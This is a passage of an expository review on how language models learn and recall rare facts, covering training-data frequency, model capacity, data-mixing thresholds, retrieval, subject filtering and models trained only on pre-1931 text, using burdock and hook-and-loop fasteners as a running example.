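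The researchers first found facts that the model began to answer correctly at a particular checkpoint and kept answering correctly afterwards. A typical one was that the architect Fumihiko Maki is a citizen of Japan. In the batch just before that checkpoint, they replaced every document that mentioned both Maki and Japan with an unrelated one, which changed between 0.5% and 4.7% of the batch. They did this for two model sizes and two points in training, and repeated each run five times.

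Accuracy on the chosen facts fell but stayed between 30.7 and 66.5 percentage points above the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer for that kind of question. When the researchers instead removed every document that mentioned *either* name, the model failed to learn the facts at all. This removed between 17% and 44% of the batch, although accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

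Counting the documents that mention both names therefore misses part of how a model learns a fact. The model may have learned some of it from earlier batches, which Nadkarni and colleagues left unchanged, so their experiment can't show that the documents they removed were unimportant. The model may also link the two names through other documents. The researchers didn't distinguish between these explanations.

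They also ran the reverse experiment, moving supporting documents earlier in training so that the model would learn the facts sooner. Accuracy rose but did not reach 100%, even though the model had learned all of those facts by the next checkpoint in the original run.

Many exam questions don't contain two clear names to search for, so the researchers found related documents with BM25, a standard search method that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives more weight to rare words. Replacing the 1,000 best matches per question cut the smaller model's accuracy on a set of science questions from 89.8% to 48.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Moving matches forward raised the larger model's accuracy on science questions it hadn't yet learned from 11.9% to 59.4%. The matched documents often didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so text that is only about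 the right subject seems to help too.

This is mildly encouraging for a field like botany, because a model's knowledge of how burdock spreads may draw on many pages that mention the plant but not its hooks. It also means that nobody can say exactly which documents a corpus would need.

### Why wording matters as well as count

A model may learn very different things from ten copies of one sentence and from ten different sentences that state the same fact, even though both count as ten occurrences. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models*, a series of controlled experiments, using 100,000 invented people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city, and a program turned these into short biographies with one sentence per attribute. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996 and worked in Menlo Park, California.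 Since the people were fictional, the model could only have learned about them from the biographies.

The researchers varied how the text presented each person. In the plainest version, every person had one biography in a fixed wording and order. Other versions gave each person several biographies in different words, shuffled the sentences, or replaced "she" or "he" with the person's full name.

After training on everyone's biography, the model was fine-tuned on questions and answers about some of the people to teach it the question format. It was then tested on questions about the others, which it should be able to answer if it could use the information in their biographies.

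In a second part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), the model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly with one biography per person and 96.6% with five reworded and shuffled biographies per person.

According to MBZUAI's *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a university's summary of a talk on the experiments, a model can predict the single biographies perfectly and still be impossible to fine-tune to give a person's birthday. The likely reason is that next-token training rewards a correct prediction however the model reaches it. If Menlo Park always follows the same five sentences, the model can predict it from the whole passage without connecting it with Anya's name alone, but a question supplies only the name. When the order of the sentences varies, the name is the only clue that remains, so the model has to connect the city with it.

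The researchers also got good results by mixing the questions and answers into pretraining instead of saving them for fine-tuning. Accuracy was then above 85% even with only one biography per person. They compare this to studying to pass the test. Real corpora do contain questions and answers, but mostly about common facts.

The document counts in the previous sections therefore don't measure how many different wordings of a fact a model has seen. A page copied to a hundred sites adds a hundred to the count but only one wording, which gives developers a good reason to delete duplicates. Popular facts appear in many wordings because thousands of people write about them independently. A fact found only in one trade manual appears in that manual's wording, however many times the manual is copied.

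The wording of test questions, by contrast, made no significant difference in a study by Calderon and colleagues. They compared questions close to a Wikipedia passage with naturally reworded ones, in 104 statistical tests across 13 models. The two results are compatible if the facts they tested, all from Wikipedia, had already appeared in different wordings elsewhere on the web.

### How many facts fit in a model

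A model has a finite number of parameters, so it can store only a limited amount of information. Information is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the amount in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Identifying one of n equally likely options takes log2 n bits.

Storing the facts about one person in the invented biographies takes about 43 to 56 bits. The birth date takes 16 bits because there are 67,200 possibilities (200 years, 12 months and 28 days). The birth city, university, major and employer each have roughly 100 to 1,000 options and take 7 to 10 bits. The work city adds nothing because the employer determines it.

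Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in the part of *Physics of Language Models* on capacity, trained models on such biographies and found that they stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if they saw each fact 1,000 times. With only 100 exposures per fact, the capacity of GPT-2, an older type of model, fell to about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in training, so a single pass over the web may expose a model to the capital of the United States more than a million times.

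Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much can language models memorize?*, trained models on text with no pattern to learn, so the models could only memorise it. They increased the amount of data until the total stored stopped rising. Hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a different family of small models, which stored only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter. The figure evidently depends on the model and on how one measures it.

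For a model with 7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, the estimates work out as follows, taking 50 bits per person:

| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model | Invented biographies that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random data, small models (2026) | 0.8 | 5.6 billion bits | 112 million |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 | 14 billion bits | 280 million |
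| Random data, GPT-style models (2025) | 3.6 | 25 billion bits | 504 million |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Fairly small models do not know every fact in an encyclopedia, though this estimate implies that they should.

This is partly because a real model also uses parameters for grammar, reasoning and everything else it learns from text. It also depends on how often facts appear in the training data. In the worked example at the start of this report, 90% of facts appeared at most ten times, far fewer than a thousand.

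He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, came close to testing capacity and exposure separately. They trained existing models directly on 46 million facts from Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, and sampled the facts with the highest loss more often. At 2 bits per parameter, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, could store about 565 bits per fact, many times what a name or date needs. It scored 81.6% on a measure of how closely its answers matched the correct ones. All the models did worse on rarely mentioned people, places and relations than on popular ones. The 13-billion-parameter model was not much better on the rare ones than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, so extra capacity alone does not ensure that a model learns rare facts.

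### Rare facts that are stored but hard to reach

Kandpal and colleagues interpreted wrong answers about rare facts as knowledge the model had never acquired. That was reasonable for BLOOM, but Calderon and colleagues found something different in recent, much larger models. Of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98%, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they answered without thinking, meaning without first working through intermediate steps.

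In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model had failed to store 85% of the facts, while the 27-billion-parameter model had failed to store 23%. Over the same range, the share of facts that were stored but unusable rose, peaking at 40% when the models answered without thinking.

In a test that sorted facts by how often people view the Wikipedia pages they came from, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts in the most viewed fifth and 94.5% of those in the least viewed fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking raised recall by 20 percentage points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones. Since every fact in the test took a single step, thinking probably helped the model retrieve the answers rather than work them out.

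Reverse questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the direction of the source text and 74% in reverse. The difference disappeared when the answer appeared in a multiple-choice list. A model may therefore fail to name burdock when asked which plant clings with tiny hooks, but still pick it from a list, which an inventor rarely has.

These facts are rare only by Wikipedia's standards. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) covers more obscure facts, with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many questions in the hardest tiers are about computer scientists whose work few people have cited. Models had to name the person's subfield and something real connected with them, such as a paper. The best models scored about 22% to 28% on the hardest tier, and Li attributes part of that to luck. When models fail to recall facts this obscure, the main reason is probably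 still that they haven't stored them.

Li found that across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the overall score. Model size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, with a gain of 0.13 points a month that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On reasoning tests, however, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. Better training methods can fit a skill into fewer parameters, but an arbitrary fact such as a date still takes up some of the model's capacity.

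The relationship between model size and score is partly built into the test, because Li sorted the questions by the smallest of six reference models that answered them correctly and discarded those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. Models that tend to decline when unsure, as several recent Claude models do, also scored lower, so a low score can reflect caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

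### Size and topic frequency in one formula

Li's test shows the effect of model size but doesn't measure how much text exists on each subject. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) examined both in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics formed six groups, each running from broad to narrow, such as from "Education" to "School dropout prevention in rural areas". References are suitable for testing recall because a model has to recall them exactly and a program can check them.

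The models produced 8,913 references. The checking service SourceVerify compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with online catalogues. Correct fields raised the reference's accuracy score and contradicted fields lowered it. A language model then judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. The quality of a reference is its accuracy multiplied by its relevance, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four compared its ratings with those of human reviewers. The service matched the reviewers on 94.4% of ratings and never passed a reference they considered fake.

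The formula fits the results of 16 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(α log10 P + β log10 S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly literature. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. The best fit had α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19.

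The explanation that Smith and colleagues offer is about interference. A model has to represent far more facts than it has independent dimensions to put them in. One can picture each fact as an arrow in a space with N dimensions. At most N arrows can all be at right angles to one another, so beyond that number they overlap, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. When the model reads out one fact, it gets the signal from that fact's arrow plus some noise from the others. Two random arrows typically overlap by about 1/√N, so the model recalls a fact only if

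f^b > 1/√N

where f is how often the fact appears in training and b sets how quickly the signal grows with repetition. More parameters raise N and lower the noise. More text raises f and strengthens the signal.

Facts within a topic follow a power law like the one for words. If the k-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to S^d / k^a, the inequality can be solved for k, the number of facts that rise above the noise:

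k ∝ S^(d/a) × N^(1/(2ab))

The exponent d is below 1 because a new paper usually adds new facts and only partly repeats old ones. If N grows as a power of P, then log k is a weighted sum of log P and log S, which is the expression inside the brackets of the main formula. The researchers added σ to keep the result between 0 and 1. They describe the formula as motivated by this account, not derived from it, and their data can't show that interference is the cause.

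With the fitted numbers, the formula gives these scores:

| Parameters | 100 works on the topic | 10,000 works | 1 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Each move down a column is smaller than each move along a row (5.8 to 8.8 times against 100 times), yet it usually raises the score by a similar amount or more. Near the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight, this trade can be put as a single number. Among the Llama models, quality rose by about 0.224 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Across all the families it rose by about 0.080 for every tenfold increase in literature. Dividing gives

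0.224 / 0.080 = 2.8, and 10^2.8 ≈ 630

A tenfold increase in parameters therefore offsets a roughly 600-fold decrease in literature. OpenAlex lists about 1.2 million works on climate change and about 1,400 on climate-smart agriculture for smallholders, a ratio of about 870. A model ten times larger should cite work on smallholder farming about as well as the smaller model cites work on climate change.

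The figure of 600 combines a fit within a single model family with a fit across families. Taking both numbers from the main formula gives 1.48 / 0.46 ≈ 3.22, and 10^3.22 is about 1,650. The factor is better read as a range from hundreds to a couple of thousand. It is also of little practical use to developers, because S counts existing publications, and they cannot increase the literature on a topic such as smallholder farming 600-fold.

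The overall fit has an R² of 0.60. Model size alone explains 42% of the variation, and the amount of literature on a topic explains another 18%. Fits within single model families have R² values between 0.74 and 0.94, but they use one average score per model and so leave out the differences between topics. These values should be compared with the 0.79 from the same kind of fit across all 16 models. The Mistral and Qwen families also had only three models each, and a line can fit three points closely even when the underlying relationship is weak.

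Training choices that P and S don't measure can change scores as much as a severalfold increase in parameters. For example, the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 scored 0.61 and 0.45, respectively.

S is also only a proxy for how often the training data mentions a topic. The fit used none of the developers' corpora, and a count of publications mixes how many facts a topic has with how often people repeat them. A trade with a long craft tradition and few academic papers would get a low S even if hobbyists discuss it constantly online. References also may not represent other knowledge, because they are unusually exact. A model can understand how a burr works without being able to cite anyone on it.

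Quality rose with the amount of literature in 37 of the 38 models, including those excluded from the main fit. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The correct references had a median of 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. The smallest Llama gave nine references for political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

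The formula becomes unreliable when extrapolated to models much larger than those used to fit it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the dropout topic. The published coefficients, which are rounded, give about 33 trillion. Both figures are more than 80 times the size of the largest model in the fit.

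DeepSeek V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. In such models, total parameter count predicts recall better than the number of parameters used per token, as Li also found (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). This makes sense if each fact is stored in whichever part of the model handles its subject.

### Document lookup and its limit

If a fact is too rare for a model to recall, the simplest remedy is to show the model a document that states it. Kandpal and colleagues tried this with GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 20 billion parameters, by adding the 300 words of Wikipedia around the correct answer to the prompt. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all on rare facts, and the models then did better on questions about rare facts than on questions about common ones, as people had.

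In practice, a system must first find the relevant passage. When BM25 retrieved three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question, the models beat their unaided scores at every level of frequency, and rare facts again gained most. BM25 was slightly less successful for facts with few supporting documents, but this drop was small compared with the drop in unaided recall. A small model with a search engine can therefore answer many questions that would otherwise require a very large model.

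Lookup shares the corpus's gaps in unwritten and paywalled material, and it works only for someone who knows what to search for. Questions in these tests name their subject, so a question about where Dante was born already contains the best search term. Someone with a jammed zip is unlikely to search for a weed, even though its hooked burrs suggest another way to fasten a coat. Search methods that compare meaning instead of words have the same problem, because a page about a weed and a question about a coat are not close in meaning.

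Many models now write their own searches, but a model has to recall burdock before it can look it up, and that recall is probably biased. When Li had GPT-5 write questions about facts at every level of obscurity, about 82% of them fell in the two easiest tiers, whatever the prompt asked for. A model that has to suggest a plant worth reading about will presumably lean towards familiar ones too.

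## What happens when a field's share of the training data is raised, lowered or removed

Developers set a field's share of the training text when they choose filters and decide how often to repeat each source. Doubling the amount of botany in that text may not double the number of botanical facts a model learns. In controlled experiments, models have learned almost nothing from a source until its share passed a threshold, and then most of its facts soon afterwards.

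### Thresholds in model size and mixing ratio

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, used invented biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used, but mixed them into web text from FineWeb-Edu. The mixing ratio r is the fraction of training tokens that came from the biographies. Whenever a biography came up in training, a program shuffled its five sentences and picked one of five wordings for each. In the test, the model had to finish a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and only an exact match counted.

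Gu and colleagues kept the number of people at 320,000 and the mixing ratio fixed, and trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters. The smaller models recalled almost nothing. Past a certain size, recall rose quickly to more than 60%, and that size was larger when the mixing ratio was lower. They call these jumps phase transitions, a term from physics for abrupt changes such as water freezing.

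Changing the mixing ratio had a similar effect. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing while biographies made up 25% or less of its text, and it improved steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, had near-zero recall at 30% and 80% recall at 40%. Recall also jumped in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, though those runs were shorter and used fewer people.

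In three runs with the 70-million-parameter model, the researchers adjusted the length of training so that each model read the same amount of biography text. This separates a fact's share of the text from the number of times it appears.

| Biographies' share of tokens | Total training tokens | Biography tokens read | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 billion | 12.8 billion | 0.5% |
| 40% | 32 billion | 12.8 billion | 39.7% |
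| 80% | 16 billion | 12.8 billion | 87.1% |

Random guessing scores 0.4%. The three models saw each biography equally often, so the number of exposures can't explain the difference. They differed in how much other text they had to learn alongside the biographies. Studies that count documents in a finished corpus can't detect this effect, because a fact's count and its share rise together in a single corpus.

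At a 20% share, recall stayed near zero even when the researchers trained up to 16 times longer, until each biography had appeared hundreds or thousands of times. Above a 40% share, halving the share roughly doubled the time the 70-million-parameter model took to reach 40% recall. At 25%, the model took more than twice the time predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the larger shares.

The effect also applies to a mathematical skill, not only to names and dates. The researchers replaced the pages about slopes in a collection of mathematics text with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. Models learned the skill only above a threshold in model size and in the collection's share of the training data.

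### Why a model ignores facts it has room for

The 70-million-parameter model had more than enough capacity for the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model can store 2 bits per parameter, which would give this one about 140 million bits, and 320,000 biographies at 50 bits each need only 16 million. Gu and colleagues attribute the failure to how the model allocates its capacity. Training lowers the average loss over all the text, and capacity used for biographies is no longer available for predicting web pages. They compare this to the knapsack problem, in which a bag of limited size must be filled with the most valuable mix of goods.

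The quantity that training lowers is

total loss = r × (loss on biographies) + (1 − r) × (loss on web text)

Storing one more bit about the biographies lowers the total by r × p, where p is how often each fact comes up in the biography text. All the facts come up equally often, so each bit lowers the total by the same amount until the model has stored all the facts.

The return on web text diminishes. The first bits go to very common patterns, and later bits to rarer ones. Loss on web text typically falls with a model's capacity M as C + A/M^α, where C, A and α are constants. One more bit spent on web text therefore lowers the total by (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1), which shrinks as the model grows. An ideal model starts storing biographies when

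r × p > (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1)

A small model still gains more from web text, so it spends everything there. Since every biographical fact has the same value, they all become worth storing at the same point, and this produces the jump. When r is small, 1 − r is close to 1, and the lowest share that works is roughly

r_threshold ∝ 1 / (p × M^(α+1))

To test this, Gu and colleagues made some biographies more common than others and looked for the frequency at which recall fell below 80%. This threshold was proportional to 1/M^1.15, reasonably close to the 1/M^1.28 that the formula predicted with α estimated from the models' loss on web text. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer (10^1.15 ≈ 14). If a 1-billion-parameter model needed a fact to appear 1,000 times in every trillion tokens, a 10-billion-parameter model would need about 70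 appearances, and a 100-billion-parameter model about five.

Smith and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in parameters offsets a several-hundredfold decrease in the literature on a topic. This looks very different, but they counted publications. New papers mostly add new facts, so a topic with 14 times as many papers probably doesn't state each of its facts 14 times as often.

The theory describes the best that any model of a given capacity could do, not how training gets there. Forgetting could also produce a threshold, if a model loses a rare fact before the fact appears again in training. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that suggested a minimum frequency for that reason, and their experiments don't clearly distinguish between the two explanations.

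The 20% and 40% shares are also far larger than any real field gets. Industrial pages make up 0.9% of a filtered web corpus. The threshold applies to each fact's frequency, not to the field as a whole, and a real field contains both common and rare facts. Raising its share should therefore bring more of the rarer facts above the threshold, rather than all of the field's facts at once. Gu and colleagues expect jumps to be harder to see in mixed material. Using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of frequency, they found that the popularity threshold for facts fell as a power of model size in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The relationship is loose across families, and their estimate of GPT-4's size from it was 514 billion parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

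This matters for developers who choose a mixture by training tiny models on many candidate mixtures, as Wettig and colleagues did. A tiny model may learn nothing from a small technical source that would help a large model. The source would then look useless in the test, and the developer would drop it.

### Keeping fewer facts, or stating them more briefly

A developer who can't raise a source's share can still raise the formula's p, the frequency of each fact within the source. One way is to delete part of the source and repeat the rest more often. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million people, keeping the biographies' share at 20%.

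| People kept | Facts recalled, out of those for all 1.28 million |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

The model learned roughly 90 times as many facts when its training data covered 56% of the people as when it covered all of them. When the data covered a quarter of the people, the model learned nearly all the facts it was trained on, but fewer in total than at 56%. The model learns the most when the number of people is just below a threshold, and slightly exceeding that threshold loses almost all the facts.

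The other remedy is to restate facts compactly, so that each takes fewer tokens and can appear more often. The researchers tested this on real Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people, with ten rewordings of each opening paragraph. They added short entries giving only a name, birth date and occupation, and kept the total share of the training data at 10%. They asked the model for each person's month and year of birth. When the short entries came to 10% as many tokens as the original biographies, the model recalled four times as many dates as before, the same gain as from deleting half of the biographies. At 30%, it recalled 20 times as many. Average scores on five general tests fell by about two percentage points or less.

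These methods give up some breadth to make recall of the rest more reliable. Random deletion might remove burdock from a botany archive. A compact entry with three fields could record that burdock spreads its seeds with hooks, but it wouldn't have room to explain how a hook grips and lets go, which is what an inventor would find useful.

### Early, late or only in fine-tuning

A developer with a small collection of text on one field also has to decide when to train the model on it. The traditional plan is to pretrain on general text and then fine-tune on the collection. *Does your data spark joy?* (2024) instead tested raising the share of specialised sources near the end of pretraining. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, this raised scores by up to 6.9 percentage points on MMLU, 8.3 on school mathematics problems and 6.2 on short programming tasks. The final phase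 worked best at 10% to 20% of training. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) describes late specialised training as part of modern recipes. Olmo 3's 100-billion-token stage after pretraining is an example.

A model may lose what it learned in late training when a developer or customer fine-tunes it on something else. This is known as catastrophic forgetting, and *Beyond Data Schedule* notes that its severity varies a great deal with the kind of training.

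In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested whether including specialised data in pretraining helps a model retain that knowledge through later fine-tuning. They pretrained small models on C4, trained them on a specialised collection such as music, and then fine-tuned them on an unrelated subject such as chemistry. In some runs, they also mixed part of the specialised collection into pretraining. They measured loss on unseen text instead of exam scores, because models this small score close to chance on exams.

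Immediately after the music stage, models pretrained on some music predicted it about as well as models pretrained on none. After the chemistry stage, the models with early exposure had forgotten less of the music. A developer who tested the models only before release would have missed this benefit.

The models with early exposure had also trained on more music in total, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which every model trained on the collection once. Keeping all of it for the music stage gave the best result right after that stage. Moving some into pretraining worsened that result, but the model kept more of its musical ability after the chemistry stage. Feng and colleagues suggest that early mixing leads a model to represent the field in separate features, which later training disturbs less. *Mix Early, Forget Less*, a 2026 conference paper on very similar experiments, found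 that giving the field a few per cent of the pretraining mixture was enough.

Training on a field's text early can also make a model better in that field. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on a field's text in both pretraining and fine-tuning outperformed models trained on it only in fine-tuning. In a 1-billion-parameter model, devoting 2% of pretraining to mathematical proofs raised accuracy on a set of mathematics questions by up to six percentage points. The gains were larger for music notation and formal proofs than for chemistry, which web text covers better. In a Japanese translation test, they were also larger when the general text contained less Japanese.

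Collections of about 30 million tokens, equivalent to perhaps 300 specialist books, worked better when they were introduced late in pretraining. When a small collection was repeated many times from the start, the model began to memorise the wording. A collection of only 3 million tokens was repeated too often even when it was introduced late.

These results are compatible with the thresholds for facts, because loss also falls when a model learns a field's vocabulary and typical sentence patterns, which recur throughout the text. A 2% share may be enough for the model to learn these but too small for it to recall a particular fact.

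### Removing a subject

Some developers remove a subject from the training data, usually because they don't want the model to help people cause harm. Their experiments also show how much of a field a model can learn from the rest of its training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to dangerous uses of biology from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their strictest filter discarded about 8% of pretraining documents, including many harmless ones, because the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They trained the filtered models on the remaining text for slightly more than one pass, to match the number of tokens used for an unfiltered model.

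The filtered models scored at chance on questions about the removed subject when the test presented each possible answer separately. They did better when the options appeared together, which makes it easier to guess from the wording. Their scores on unrelated subjects and common-sense reasoning did not fall. Fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens from the missing area restored little of the knowledge.

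Supplying the text in the prompt worked much better. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of research papers and added the matching summary to each question. The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the summary at hand, so the result shows that the filtered models could still answer simple questions from a text on the subject, but not that they could reason about it like a specialist.

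Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how removing one field affects its neighbours. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, they tried to remove it while keeping biology, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. One method deleted whole documents. The others filtered individual tokens, so an article about farming could stay in the corpus with only its sentence on food poisoning filtered. One version left the medical tokens in the input but didn't train the model to predict them, and another replaced them with a placeholder.

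Models trained on the filtered text scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering lowered scores slightly in biology, the field closest to medicine, and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. When asked medical questions in ordinary language, the models gave correct answers at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

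The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, both for placeholders and for document filtering. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with placeholders, and about 1/30 to match the largest one trained on filtered documents. Unfiltered models learned more medicine as they grew, while filtered ones had little or no medical text to learn from.

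The difference between the two filters suggests that models learn a good deal from passing mentions. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which was trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from quotations inside them. A model can therefore learn about a field from pages that no classifier would assign to that field. For example, it could learn about burdock from a hiking blog or a guide to grooming dogs.

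When medical text was filtered out of the training data, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could still tell medical tokens from others nearly as well as one reading an unfiltered model. But it did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. The filtered model had learned from the remaining text roughly which tokens are medical, but not how medicine is divided into fields.

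### Training only on text from before a cut-off year

Researchers can also discard all training text written after a certain year, which removes later ideas from every field at once. They do this mainly to study history or to test forecasting fairly. Telling an ordinary model to ignore what it knows is a poor substitute. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites an experiment in which this instruction left a 52% gap between the model and one that lacked the knowledge.

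*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists several other projects. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, and the 4-billion-parameter Ranke models have cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) gives the rule that the ChronoGPT models follow. If τ is the cut-off date, then every text must satisfy

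date(text) ≤ τ

in both pretraining and instruction tuning. Instruction tuning makes the rule easy to break, because developers often use a modern model to write the examples.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens, mostly from books in Harvard's library. The team removed web addresses, library stamps and details that modern editors had added. They built a new tokenizer from the old text because an existing one would have contained modern words. For instruction tuning, they required every answer to come from a pre-1913 document and to use only that document's words, plus common function words such as "the".

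They then asked several historical models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged the answers.

| Model | Cut-off | Parameters | Earlier events described correctly | With the correct year too | Later events described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, chat version | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 34.5% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, best version | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 20.3% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
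| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A low score on later events is good evidence against leakage only if the model can recall earlier ones. TimeCapsuleLLM's score of zero is very weak evidence because the model could recall hardly any events. The contrast between scores on earlier and later events is much stronger for talkie-1930.

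Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own model, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a fault in library records. For a journal, the recorded date can be the year the series began, so later volumes got through the filter. They also warn that their test would miss subtler leakage, such as modern social attitudes.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the 13-billion-parameter model that did best in the test. It learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. The newsletter article *Talkie* reports that the team trained a classifier to find anachronisms, but the model still knew some details of the Second World War and what followed. Levine and colleagues show it naming Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listing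 laws he signed. Its failures to predict later ideas are therefore easier to interpret than its successes, which might come from later text that got into the training data.

### What a model without later knowledge can work out

To measure what the old text lacked, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web pages, with the same design and amount of computation as talkie. The modern model did better on standard tests, but removing questions that a person in 1930 couldn't have understood roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

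The team suspects that poor scans of old pages and a different balance of subjects contribute to the remaining gap. Wording also affects accuracy. Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday scenes from HellaSwag in older English and replaced modern activities with period ones, such as baking at a hearth. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. A model can therefore fail on a familiar situation because the words are unfamiliar, which would also hamper an inventor who describes a problem to it in another trade's vocabulary.

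Programming offers a cleaner test of reasoning about new ideas, since electronic computers didn't exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues gave the old-text models a few example Python programs and asked them to write others, with 100 attempts at each. The models solved far fewer problems than their modern twins, and every success was either a single line or a small change to an example. In the best one, talkie was given a program that encodes a message by shifting letters along the alphabet, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Its training text contained nothing about Python, but it must have learned from old books on arithmetic and codes that subtraction undoes addition.

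Talkie did much worse at predicting the course of history. Short descriptions of events after 1930 were increasingly improbable under the model, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its answers described a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

The medical experiments fit the same pattern. The rest of the training data can supply knowledge that recurs across many fields, such as grammar, arithmetic or the idea of reversing an operation, but not a specific fact that nothing else implies, such as the symptoms of a particular disease. Using burdock as the basis for a fastener requires both kinds of knowledge. A language model that had read no botany could probably work out from mechanics that small hooks catch in loops, but it couldn't know that burdock has such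 hooks.

Levine and colleagues propose testing whether historical models can arrive at inventions made after their cut-off, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent. Hook-and-loop tape would suit such a test, because Talkie's training text probably covers burrs and weaving, and George de Mestral's American patent came 25 years after the model's 1930 cut-off. Nylon also came after the cut-off, so even a model that found the analogy with burrs would have to propose another material for the hooks.

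## Whether models can combine facts they read in separate documents

A borrowed idea usually joins two facts that nobody has written down together. For example, a botany page describes burdock's hooks, and a textile manual describes cloth with loops on its surface. Training on each document adjusts the model's parameters to predict that document better. It doesn't reward the model for connecting the two, so researchers have tested whether models connect them anyway.

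### The reversal curse

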